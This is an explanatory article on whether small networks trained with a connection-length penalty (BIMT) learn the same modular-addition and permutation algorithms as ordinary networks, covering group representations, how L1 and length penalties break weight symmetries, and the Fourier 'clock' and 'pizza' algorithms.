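# Do networks trained with a connection-length penalty learn the same algorithms for modular addition and permutation composition as ordinary networks?

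## What are the tasks, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer a network that solves them?

A neural network learns by adjusting many weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Its designers choose the training procedure but not the method the trained network uses, and nobody can read that method directly from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it more narrowly as translating the inner computations of networks into algorithms that people can understand.

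Much of the most complete work on reverse-engineering neural networks concerns very small networks trained on problems whose mathematics is well understood. Two such problems are modular addition and the composition of permutations. Researchers have reverse-engineered ordinary networks that solve them and found Fourier features or, more generally, group representations. Separately, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained networks on the same problems with a penalty on connection length and obtained circuits sparse enough to draw. Comparing the two sets of findings requires some vocabulary, most of it from elementary group theory.

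### Two tables with missing entries

Addition modulo p is arithmetic on a clock face with p hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the count restarts after 12. Liu and colleagues used p = 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. The numbers run from 0 to 58, so the full addition table has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries.

A permutation of four objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 24. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other; here ab means "first b, then a". Let a swap 1 and 2, and let b send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, leaving 4 alone. Under ab, object 1 goes to 2 and then back to 1, object 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and object 3 goes to 1 and then to 2, so ab swaps 2 and 3. But ba swaps 1 and 3, so unlike addition, composition depends on the order. The table of all compositions has 24 × 24 = 576 entries.

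Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, turned tables like these into classification problems. The network receives two symbols and must pick a third from a fixed list. It trains on a random part of the table and is tested on filling in the rest, "much like solving a Sudoku puzzle". The symbols have no internal structure, so the network gets neither the digits of a number nor the arrangement that a permutation produces. Liu and colleagues held out 20% of each table for testing, roughly 700 sums and 115 products of permutations. A random guess is right once in 59 tries for addition and once in 24 for permutations.

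Because the symbols are bare, only the pattern of the table can matter. Power and colleagues point out that, for a prime p, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p have the same table once the symbols are renamed, so a network cannot tell them apart. Any structure inside a trained network therefore comes from the operation or the training, not from how people write numbers.

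### The parts of the network

The first part is the embedding, a table that holds one learned vector for each symbol. Liu and colleagues used vectors of 32 numbers, joined the vectors for a and b end to end, and fed the result to two layers of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The ordinary networks in the later comparisons mostly use the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear map, which cannot multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

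Training lowers a loss, which is small when the correct logit is well above the others. Experimenters often also push the weights toward zero during training. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its current value at each step, so large weights shrink the most. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. It pushes small weights as hard as large ones, so it drives many weights to zero or very near it. The length penalty is an L1 penalty that multiplies each weight's absolute value by the distance between the two neurons it connects.

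The standard way to test whether a part of a trained network matters is ablation, which means removing the part, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring the change in accuracy or loss. If performance collapses, that is good evidence that the network was using the part. An unchanged result is weaker evidence that the network wasn't using it, because another part may have been doing the same job.

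### Memorizing the table or finding the rule

A network can fit its training examples by memorizing them one by one or by learning a rule that holds for the whole table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the p² entries of the addition table with the single rule that generates them, and notes that either solution can fit the training data perfectly. Sometimes a network only memorizes. Power and colleagues tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 and saw no generalization within their training budget, even with 95% of the table available.

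More surprisingly, a network can do both in sequence. In the best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They named this delayed generalization grokking. The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

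A network can change its method even after it fits its training data. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides training on modular addition into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The general mechanism grows gradually while the memorized answers still dominate, and then weight decay removes the memorizing components and test accuracy jumps. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the slow start. Early in training, a network behaves approximately like a model with fixed features. The paper proves that no such model that treats the symbols interchangeably can reach a small error on modular addition unless its training set contains at least a constant fraction of the addition table.

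The role of weight decay is less settled than the three-phase account might suggest. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without some form of regularization, yet the million-step run on division used no weight decay. The tasks and training lengths differ, which may explain the disagreement. The delay before generalization also depends on the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting the architecture to suit the symmetries of modular addition shortens the delay dramatically and in some settings removes it. Training pressure and architecture evidently affect when a general solution appears. High test accuracy cannot show whether they also affect which general solution appears, because it rules out a bare lookup table but does not distinguish between rules that all give correct answers.

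### The 24 permutations as a group

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where (ab)c always equals a(bc), one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 24 permutations of four objects form the group S4. The numbers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p form a cyclic group.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The six permutations that leave object 4 in place are a subgroup of S4, because doing two of them in turn still leaves 4 in place. Composing every element of a subgroup with the same group element gives a coset. If a permutation g is applied after each of these six, the coset contains the six permutations that send object 4 to the same position as g does. If g is applied first, the coset contains the six that send the same object to position 4 as g does. Either way, the 24 permutations fall into four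 cosets of six, but the two divisions are different.

Every permutation is also even or odd, according to whether an even or an odd number of exchanges produces it. The 12 even permutations have sign +1, and the 12 odd ones have sign −1. The even permutations form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its other coset. The sign of ab is the sign of a times the sign of b.

That last property makes the sign the simplest interesting example of a representation. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the sign, the matrices are single numbers. A larger example uses the 4 × 4 matrices that shuffle the four coordinates of a vector. Every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and a vector whose coordinates sum to zero still has that sum after any shuffle, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part and a three-dimensional part.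 A representation that cannot be split is called irreducible, or an irrep for short.

S4 has five irreps, and *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) gives a geometric picture for each of the three larger ones. The two-dimensional irrep comes from the three ways of dividing four objects into two pairs, which each permutation rearranges like the corners of a triangle. One three-dimensional irrep consists of the symmetries of a regular tetrahedron with the four objects at its corners. The other consists of the rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals. This second irrep equals the tetrahedron irrep multiplied by the sign of the permutation.

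The character of a representation gives, for each permutation, the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. Durham University's *Character theory* shows that for the tetrahedron irrep, this equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The character is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap of two objects, and −1 for a cycle through all four. The table below lists all the characters, with the number of permutations of each kind in brackets.

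| Irrep | Dimension | Dimension squared | Identity (1) | One exchange (6) | Two separate exchanges (3) | Three-cycle (8) | Four-cycle (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cube | 3 | 9 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A character never exceeds the dimension of its irrep, and equals it only where the matrix is the identity matrix. In the triangle row this happens for four permutations, the identity and the three double exchanges, so the triangle irrep gives all four the same matrix. The tetrahedron and cube irreps are faithful, meaning that they give all 24 permutations different matrices.

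The squared dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24, the size of the group. A function on S4 is a list of 24 numbers, one for each permutation. Each entry of an irrep's matrix is such a function, and the five irreps together have 24 entries, which are mutually orthogonal in suitable coordinates. Every function on S4 can therefore be written in exactly one way as a sum of five pieces, one from each irrep. Composition keeps these pieces separate. Since ρ(gx) = ρ(g)ρ(x), composing with a fixed g turns each matrix entry into a linear combination of entries of the same irrep.

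The value of one embedding coordinate across all 24 permutations is a function of this kind, so we can compute how much of it lies in each block. Take a coordinate that equals 1 on the six permutations that keep object 4 in place and 0 on the rest. It is an entry of the 4 × 4 shuffling matrix, so it can contain only the trivial and tetrahedron blocks. The trivial piece is its average, 1/4. The remainder is 3/4 on those six permutations and −1/4 on the other eighteen. Over the 24 permutations, the squares of the two pieces sum to 1.5 and 4.5, so three quarters of the function belongs to the tetrahedron irrep. A neuron that marks a coset may therefore also carry part of a representation, and we can't tell from its values alone which description fits the network's method.

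### On the clock, irreps are frequencies

For addition modulo an odd prime p, the irreps are easier to picture. Each whole number k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, called the frequency, gives an irrep that assigns to each number a the rotation of the plane by the angle 2πka/p. Rotating for a and then for b is the same as rotating for a + b, which is what a representation requires. The rotation matrix has entries cos(2πka/p) and ±sin(2πka/p), and multiplying two such matrices gives the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. With k = 1, the numbers sit around the circle in their usual order. With p = 7 and k = 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

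For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, each contributing one cosine and one sine, which together with the constant function make 59 functions, the size of the group. (The sum of squares looks different here because it applies to complex matrices, where each rotation splits into two one-dimensional irreps.) Breaking a function on the clock into irreps is therefore the same as taking its discrete Fourier transform. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) made this identification in *A Toy Model of Universality*, when they extended the analysis of modular addition to other groups. "Fourier features" and "representations" mean the same thing on the addition task, but only "representations" is commonly used for permutations.

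### Algorithm and circuit

To reverse-engineer a network is to explain its behaviour by a simpler procedure that its internal quantities follow. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits such an explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is the algorithm, the sequence of quantities that the network computes. The "where" is the circuit, the subset of neurons and connections that computes them, together with a dictionary from activations to the algorithm's variables. The dictionary has to be consistent. For example, if the algorithm turns a and b into angles and adds the angles, then reading the two angles from the neurons and adding them must give the same result as reading the sum from a later layer.

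The two components can vary separately. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the wiring diagram but leaves every computed quantity the same. A lookup table and a rule based on rotations can give identical answers without sharing any intermediate steps. Chughtai and colleagues make a related distinction between strong universality, in which similarly trained networks share the same features and circuits, and weak universality, in which they share only underlying principles that each network implements in its own way.

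A single network may also have more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and enumerated every candidate explanation. For the same network, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and several algorithms that passed a strict causal test. Logic gates are a harder case than group tables, because the mathematics of groups suggests far more specific intermediate quantities to look for. Still, the result is a reason for caution about inferring an algorithm from a circuit just because it looks clean.

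Liu and colleagues report 100% accuracy on both tasks, with and without the length penalty. Both kinds of network therefore give the same answers, but they may not use the same method. To find out, we have to compare the internal computations of the tidily wired networks trained with the penalty and the more tangled ones trained without it.

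## How does the length penalty work, and what should it change?

The neurons in a layer of an ordinary network have no position, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes neither the network's answers nor the usual training penalties. Liu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks look tangled for this reason, since nothing in training places neurons that work together near each other. In a brain, long connections use energy and space and delay signals. BIMT imitates this by giving each artificial neuron a position and penalizing long connections.

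Some of the tidiness that the length penalty produces could come from renumbering neurons or choosing different axes for the embedding. An ordinary network could do either without computing anything new. We can work out on paper much of what the penalty should change.

### The price of a connection

BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of length A and stacks the layers a distance y* apart. A connection from a neuron at horizontal position x to a neuron at position x′ in the next layer has length

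d = |x − x′| + y*.

Liu and colleagues included an extra factor of A in this formula in their preprint, which the journal version removes. For both addition and permutations, they chose A = 2 and y* = 0.5. A vertical connection then has length 0.5, and a connection from one end of the line to the other has length 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Per unit of weight, the penalty on the longest connection is five times the penalty on the shortest.

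The training loss adds these costs to the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|).

Here w runs over the weights between layers and b over the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. The penalty's strength, λ, was 0.1 for the first 5,000 training steps, 1 for the next 10,000 and 0.1 for the last 5,000. The embedding table also has an L1 penalty.

Since d is a sum of two terms, the penalty on the weights is the sum of an ordinary L1 penalty, 0.5 × Σ|w|, and a distance part, Σ|x − x′||w|, which depends on the layout. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) writes the penalty in this split form when it applies BIMT to recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another. Two random points on a line of length 2 are 2/3 apart on average, so the penalty on an untrained network is about 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 per unit of weight,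 and distance accounts for 57% of that. Training can reduce the distance part by making connections more vertical, but every connection still adds at least 0.5 per unit of weight. Setting A = 0 removes the distance part and leaves plain L1.

The last layer can't become fully local. Its 59 outputs (24 for permutations) span the whole line, so a neuron that contributes to all of them needs some long connections wherever it is. If it connects to all the outputs with equal strength, the penalty per unit of weight is about 1.0 when the neuron is in the middle of the line and 1.5 when it is at either end, so we should expect the neurons that feed the outputs to move toward the middle. The recurrent networks in *Growing Brains* show a similar pattern, with the important neurons in the centre and almost nothing at the edges, although their geometry is different.

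### Moving neurons without changing the function

Gradient descent is poorly suited to moving a neuron because it adjusts weights a little at a time. Suppose a neuron at position 0.2 has one incoming and one outgoing connection, each of weight 1, and both connect it to neurons at position 1.8. Each connection has length 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, so their combined penalty is 4.2. If the neuron were at position 1.8, the penalty would be only 1.0. To make this move in small steps, the network would have to strengthen the connections of a second neuron at 1.8 while weakening those of the first, and the prediction error might rise along the way.

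BIMT therefore also swaps the positions of neurons. Every 200 steps, it scores each neuron's importance by summing the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. It takes the 30 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, tries swapping each one with every other neuron in that layer, and makes the swap that lowers the total length penalty most, if any does. It repeats this procedure about 100 times over 20,000 steps. Checking every possible order is infeasible, because even the 32 embedding coordinates can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

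None of these swaps changes the function the network computes. Liu and colleagues also allow swaps among the inputs and outputs. Each answer's label moves with its output neuron, so an answer's position on the line has no fixed meaning.

Liu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on a small regression problem, predicting x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. They trained networks with no penalty, with L1, with L1 plus distance weighting, with L1 plus swaps, and with all three ingredients (full BIMT), then deleted the smallest weights and tracked the error. Full BIMT and L1 plus distance weighting performed best, ahead of L1 alone, so distance weighting produced networks that could lose more weights even without swaps. In this test, swaps mainly made the picture of the network cleaner. This is only one toy problem, but it suggests that distance weighting affects the weights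 themselves as well as their arrangement.

A network whose diagram looks sparse may still have many weak connections. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line with a thickness proportional to its size relative to the largest weight in its layer, so a weight of 1% of the maximum is practically invisible. Only ablation can show whether these weak connections matter.

### What each penalty leaves free

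Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the changes to the weights that don't affect a network's output. Two adjacent linear maps allow the most freedom, since the second map can undo any invertible change to the quantities passed between them. Where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons can generally only change places, although some functions allow a little more. For instance, a ReLU neuron's incoming weights can be doubled if its outgoing weights are halved.

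The embedding falls under the first case because no nonlinear function separates the table from the first layer of weights. If e is the embedding vector of a symbol and W is the part of the first layer that multiplies it, the hidden neurons receive We. Replacing e with Re and W with WR⁻¹, for any invertible matrix R, leaves this input unchanged. The two symbols share one table, so the weights for a and b must both change. The axes of the embedding therefore have no meaning of their own in a network without a penalty. The hidden neurons do have preferred axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

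Penalties remove some of this freedom. Weight decay depends on the sum of squared weights, which no rotation changes, so rotating the embedding and rotating the next layer back leaves the penalty the same. An L1 penalty depends on the sum of absolute values, which a rotation can change. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same sum of squares, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. In two dimensions, the points whose absolute values sum to 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the only rotations that carry the diamond onto itself are quarter turns. By the same argument, in 32 dimensions only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserve the L1 penalty of every vector.

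Weighting the penalty by distance also makes the positions of neurons matter, because moving a neuron changes the lengths of its connections. Apart from flipping signs in the embedding, mirroring the whole diagram from left to right is almost the only way left to change the network without changing its output or its penalty.

| Training | Rotate the embedding and undo it in the next layer | Flip the sign of an embedding coordinate and undo it | Reorder the neurons of a layer |
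|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No cost | No cost | No cost |
| Weight decay | No cost | No cost | No cost |
| L1 | Cost changes | No cost | No cost |
| Length penalty | Cost changes | No cost | Cost changes |

Replacing a squared penalty with an absolute (L1) penalty can make a learning method's predictions depend on how its inputs are rotated. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a method rotationally invariant if rotating all the inputs leaves its predictions the same. Ng proves that logistic regression with a squared penalty has this property, and lists networks trained by backpropagation as another example and logistic regression with an L1 penalty as a counterexample. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, extend the result to networks trained by gradient descent with a squared penalty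 on the first layer, provided that the initial weights favour no direction. They find that with an L1 penalty, training is still invariant to reordering the inputs but not to rotations in general.

The table gives the penalties exactly, but it only approximates how the networks in this study train. Liu and colleagues used the Adam optimizer for every kind of training. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so the axes can make some difference even without a penalty.

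*Growing Brains* directly tests the last column. The networks had 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. The experimenters grouped neurons by the tasks they responded to and counted how many had no neighbour from their own group. They then shuffled the important neurons at random 10,000 times and counted again. Networks trained with L1 or with no penalty had about as many isolated neurons as their shuffled versions, whereas BIMT networks had far fewer. Sparsity alone evidently doesn't put related neurons next to each other.

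BIMT could therefore be producing tidy diagrams just by rotating the embedding to axes that are easier to read, without changing what the network computes. Statisticians do something similar in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden factors. The data don't determine the axes of those factors. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit the model on arbitrary axes and then, without changing the fit, rotate it to axes that are easier to interpret.

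But a penalty that breaks rotation symmetry by depending on the axes can also change what a method learns. In one of Ng's experiments, logistic regression had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 input features, of which only one mattered. As features were added, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty but rose rapidly toward 50%, the level of guessing, with a squared penalty. Ng's features were fixed in advance, while a network learns its own embedding, so the result may not carry over to networks.

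### Does L1 line the circles up with single neurons?

Liu and colleagues found that the embeddings of their addition network form circles aligned with individual neurons. In earlier work, researchers had to search for suitable axes before they could see the circles. Liu and colleagues suggest that the alignment is "probably because embeddings are also regularized with L1", but a calculation shows that this explanation is only partly right.

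An idealized embedding might hold three circles of radius 1, each with its own frequency. Each circle needs a cosine and a sine, so six neurons are enough. The average absolute value of a cosine or sine is 2/π, or 0.64, so the L1 penalty per symbol is 6 × 0.64 = 3.8. A random rotation of the embedding spreads the same circles over all 32 neurons. Each symbol's vector still has length √3, but a typical coordinate has an absolute value of about 0.25, and the 32 absolute values add up to 7.9. The penalty is therefore about half as large when the circles stay on six neurons. The next layer's penalty favors the six-neuron arrangement even more strongly, because reading a single cosine from 32 randomly rotated coordinates takes about 4.5 times as much total weight as reading it from one neuron.

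The embedding penalty therefore gives a good reason for using few neurons. It gives no reason for putting each frequency on neurons of its own. Let one neuron hold cos θ₁ and another cos θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of a symbol at two different frequencies. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives the mixtures

(cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)/√2 and (cos θ₁ − cos θ₂)/√2.

The sum of the two cosines equals 2 cos((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) cos((θ₁ − θ₂)/2). If the angles vary independently, the average absolute value of each mixture is √2 × (2/π)² = 0.57, which is 10% less than the 0.64 for a single cosine. For p = 59 the angles are not quite independent, so the average varies slightly with the pair of frequencies, but it is always below 0.64. An L1 penalty on the embedding alone therefore favours mixing the frequencies.

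Mixing lowers the cost for sinusoids but raised it for the vector (1, 0), because (1, 0) contains a zero and a cosine is rarely near zero. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) proves a related result about varimax, a classical way of choosing axes. Varimax recovers the true factors if they are leptokurtic, meaning that their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as those of sparse factors do. Kurtosis, one measure of this, is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, for a quantity with mean zero. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and 1.5 for a cosine. Sinusoids therefore don't meet the condition, and mixing them makes them look more sparse.

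Mixing requires more weight in the next layer. Recovering cos θ₁ from the two mixtures means adding them and dividing by √2, which takes two weights of 0.71 instead of one weight of 1, so the total is 1.41 times as large. This outweighs the 10% reduction in the embedding. A network can shrink its embedding and enlarge the next layer's weights by the same factor without changing its output, and at the best balance between the two, the combined L1 penalty is proportional to the square root of the product of their L1 norms. Mixing multiplies that product by 0.90 × 1.41 = 1.27, so it raises the combined penalty by about 13%. This holds whatever the relative strength of the two penalties, as long as neither depends on distance.

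It also assumes that each hidden neuron reads just one frequency. If a hidden neuron's input is cos θ₁ + cos θ₂, separate axes require a total weight of 2 and the mixed axes only 1.41, so mixing saves weight in both places. This mixture uses less weight overall than separate axes when each hidden neuron gives the weaker frequency more than about 27% of the weight it gives the stronger one.

Rotating a single circle within its own two neurons also leaves the embedding's L1 penalty almost unchanged, because a shifted cosine has the same average absolute value. The embedding penalty alone would therefore allow any angle, but the next layer's penalty favours the angle that lets the hidden neurons get the required inputs from as few coordinates as possible.

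The alignment suggests that the hidden neurons mostly read one frequency at a time. This is informative about the computation, though perhaps not in the way the original explanation suggests. But we could rotate the embedding of any ordinary network whose hidden neurons do the same, and it would show separate circles without any change in the network's answers. Finding circles on individual neurons in only one of the two networks is therefore not evidence that they use different algorithms.

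The effect of an L1 penalty depends strongly on the basis in which it acts. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani) applies L1 to the Fourier coefficients of the embedding instead of its raw entries. This penalty would be 41% higher for the two mixtures above than for the separate cosines, since each mixture contains two coefficients of 0.71 in place of a single 1. Dalal and colleagues report that the method trains networks up to three times faster. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions also separated the frequencies for addition and multiplication, which had shared embedding dimensions in networks that learned both tasks.

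L1 could also affect how many frequencies a network keeps, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Compare one circle with three smaller circles that have the same total sum of squares, where each circle has its own neurons. The L1 penalty is √3, or about 1.7, times as large for the three circles, while a squared penalty is the same in both cases. L1 therefore favours fewer frequencies, but a network may still keep several if they reduce the prediction error enough.

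### Modularity scores

Liu and colleagues also used Newman's modularity to measure how far the wiring separates into groups. It compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share expected if the same neurons were connected at random. A score near zero means the grouping is no better than chance. The averages over five random seeds, with the reported spread, were as follows.

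| Training | Modular addition | Permutations of four objects |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.129 ± 0.012 |
| L1 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.371 ± 0.031 |
| BIMT | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 0.634 ± 0.043 |

Plain L1 accounts for about 70% of the total rise in Newman's score on addition and just under half on permutations. The rest appears when distance weighting and swaps are added. Newman's score does not depend on neurons' positions, so a swap cannot raise it directly. The gain from L1 to BIMT must therefore come from different weights, not just a better arrangement of the same ones.

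However, two networks with different weights and modularity scores can still use the same algorithm, because the score measures wiring. Rotating a BIMT network's embedding at random and undoing the rotation in the first layer leaves every hidden neuron's input and every answer unchanged. But nearly all 32 embedding neurons now connect to every active hidden neuron, so the modularity score should fall. For the same reason, an ordinary network's score may understate how separable its computation is. A fairer comparison would first rotate the ordinary network's embedding to the axes that make its wiring as sparse as possible.

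## How do ordinary networks add numbers modulo p?

Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network adds numbers by adding their angles on the circle, at a handful of frequencies. Let w = 2πk/p, so that the angle of a at frequency k is wa. For each frequency, the network carries out three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number is now a point on a circle.
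2. The middle of the network computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

Only the second step needs a nonlinear function, to compute its products. The third step is linear, because each output neuron stands for one fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights.

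### A worked example

For example, 40 + 30 = 11 modulo 59. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/59 = 6.10 degrees, so 40 is at 244.07 degrees and 30 is at 183.05 degrees. These angles add up to 427.12 degrees, which is 67.12 degrees after subtracting a full turn, the position of 11. The correct answer scores cos(0) = 1. Its neighbours 10 and 12 are 6.10 degrees away and score cos(6.10°) = 0.9943. A single frequency therefore ranks the correct answer first, but by a margin of only 0.0057.

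At frequency 4, each step is four times as large, so 12 is 24.4 degrees from the correct answer. Adding the two scores raises the margin to 0.095. At frequency 16, 12 is 97.6 degrees away and its score is negative. The table gives the scores of the correct answer and two wrong answers.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 16 | Sum of 1 and 4 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
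| 11 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.9943 | 0.9106 | −0.1327 | 1.9050 | 1.7722 |
| 26 | −0.0266 | 0.9943 | 0.9106 | 0.9677 | 1.8783 |

With all three frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 26 and 55, each 15 steps from 11, rather than the neighbours of 11. Fifteen steps at frequency 1 become 60 at frequency 4, one more than a full turn. The margin is now 3 − 1.8783 = 1.12. A network using only frequency 1 would have to make its scores about 200 times as large to get this margin, and both weight decay and an L1 penalty discourage large weights.

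Using more frequencies increases the margin further. If a network used all 29 with equal strength, the correct answer would score 29 and every wrong answer −1/2. The margin per frequency would be 1.02, compared with 0.37 for the three frequencies above. An L1 penalty favours fewer frequencies, so it works against a larger margin.

### The evidence from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appeared noticeably in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

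Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, because a periodic pattern in the weights doesn't prove that the network depends on it.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions that feed the ten waves | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
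| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without those ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss, which suggests the rest was mostly noise. These ablations are strong evidence because they test whether the five frequencies are both necessary and sufficient.

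The 433 neurons in the second row make up 85% of the hidden layer. A formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's output. So ordinary training can produce hidden neurons that each mostly handle one frequency. As the calculation for the L1 penalty showed, giving each circle its own embedding coordinates adds little to the penalty when neurons are specialized in this way.

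These experiments show what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons, which can only add their inputs and apply a ReLU, compute the products in step 2.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argue that networks can add numbers modulo p in more than one way. They compared two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. The two differed in the attention layer, which moves information between input positions. In a standard transformer, the weight given to each position depends on the inputs, which allows attention to multiply. In the other kind, they held these weights constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings.

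They call the three-step algorithm above the clock and attribute it to the standard transformer. Its logit for each frequency is

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The transformer with constant attention follows what they call the pizza algorithm. It starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

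Its direction gives half the summed angle, except that it may point the opposite way. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts of a pizza. To get the full angle, the network has to double the half angle in a way that gives the same result on both sides of the centre. Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and doesn't change when t increases by half a turn. The resulting logit is

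pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It equals 1 when a = b and is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. For p = 59, it reduces the signal at a given frequency to 2.7% of its full strength for the worst pairs.

Other frequencies can compensate for this. With frequencies 1, 4 and 16, the margin for 40 + 30 is 0.75 under the pizza formula, compared with 1.12 under the clock. For 30 + 1, the pizza margin is only 0.11, because 30 and 1 are almost opposite at frequency 1. The right answer still comes first because this pair keeps 99% of the signal at frequency 4 and 91% at frequency 16.

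Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a − b in the constant-attention network. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. The standard network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b. They also isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the two formulas with all its logits. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%.

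As Zhong and colleagues increased the input-dependent part of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher level of input-dependent attention, and one very wide transformer used the pizza algorithm even with full attention. Ordinary networks with perfect accuracy can therefore differ in how they combine the angles.

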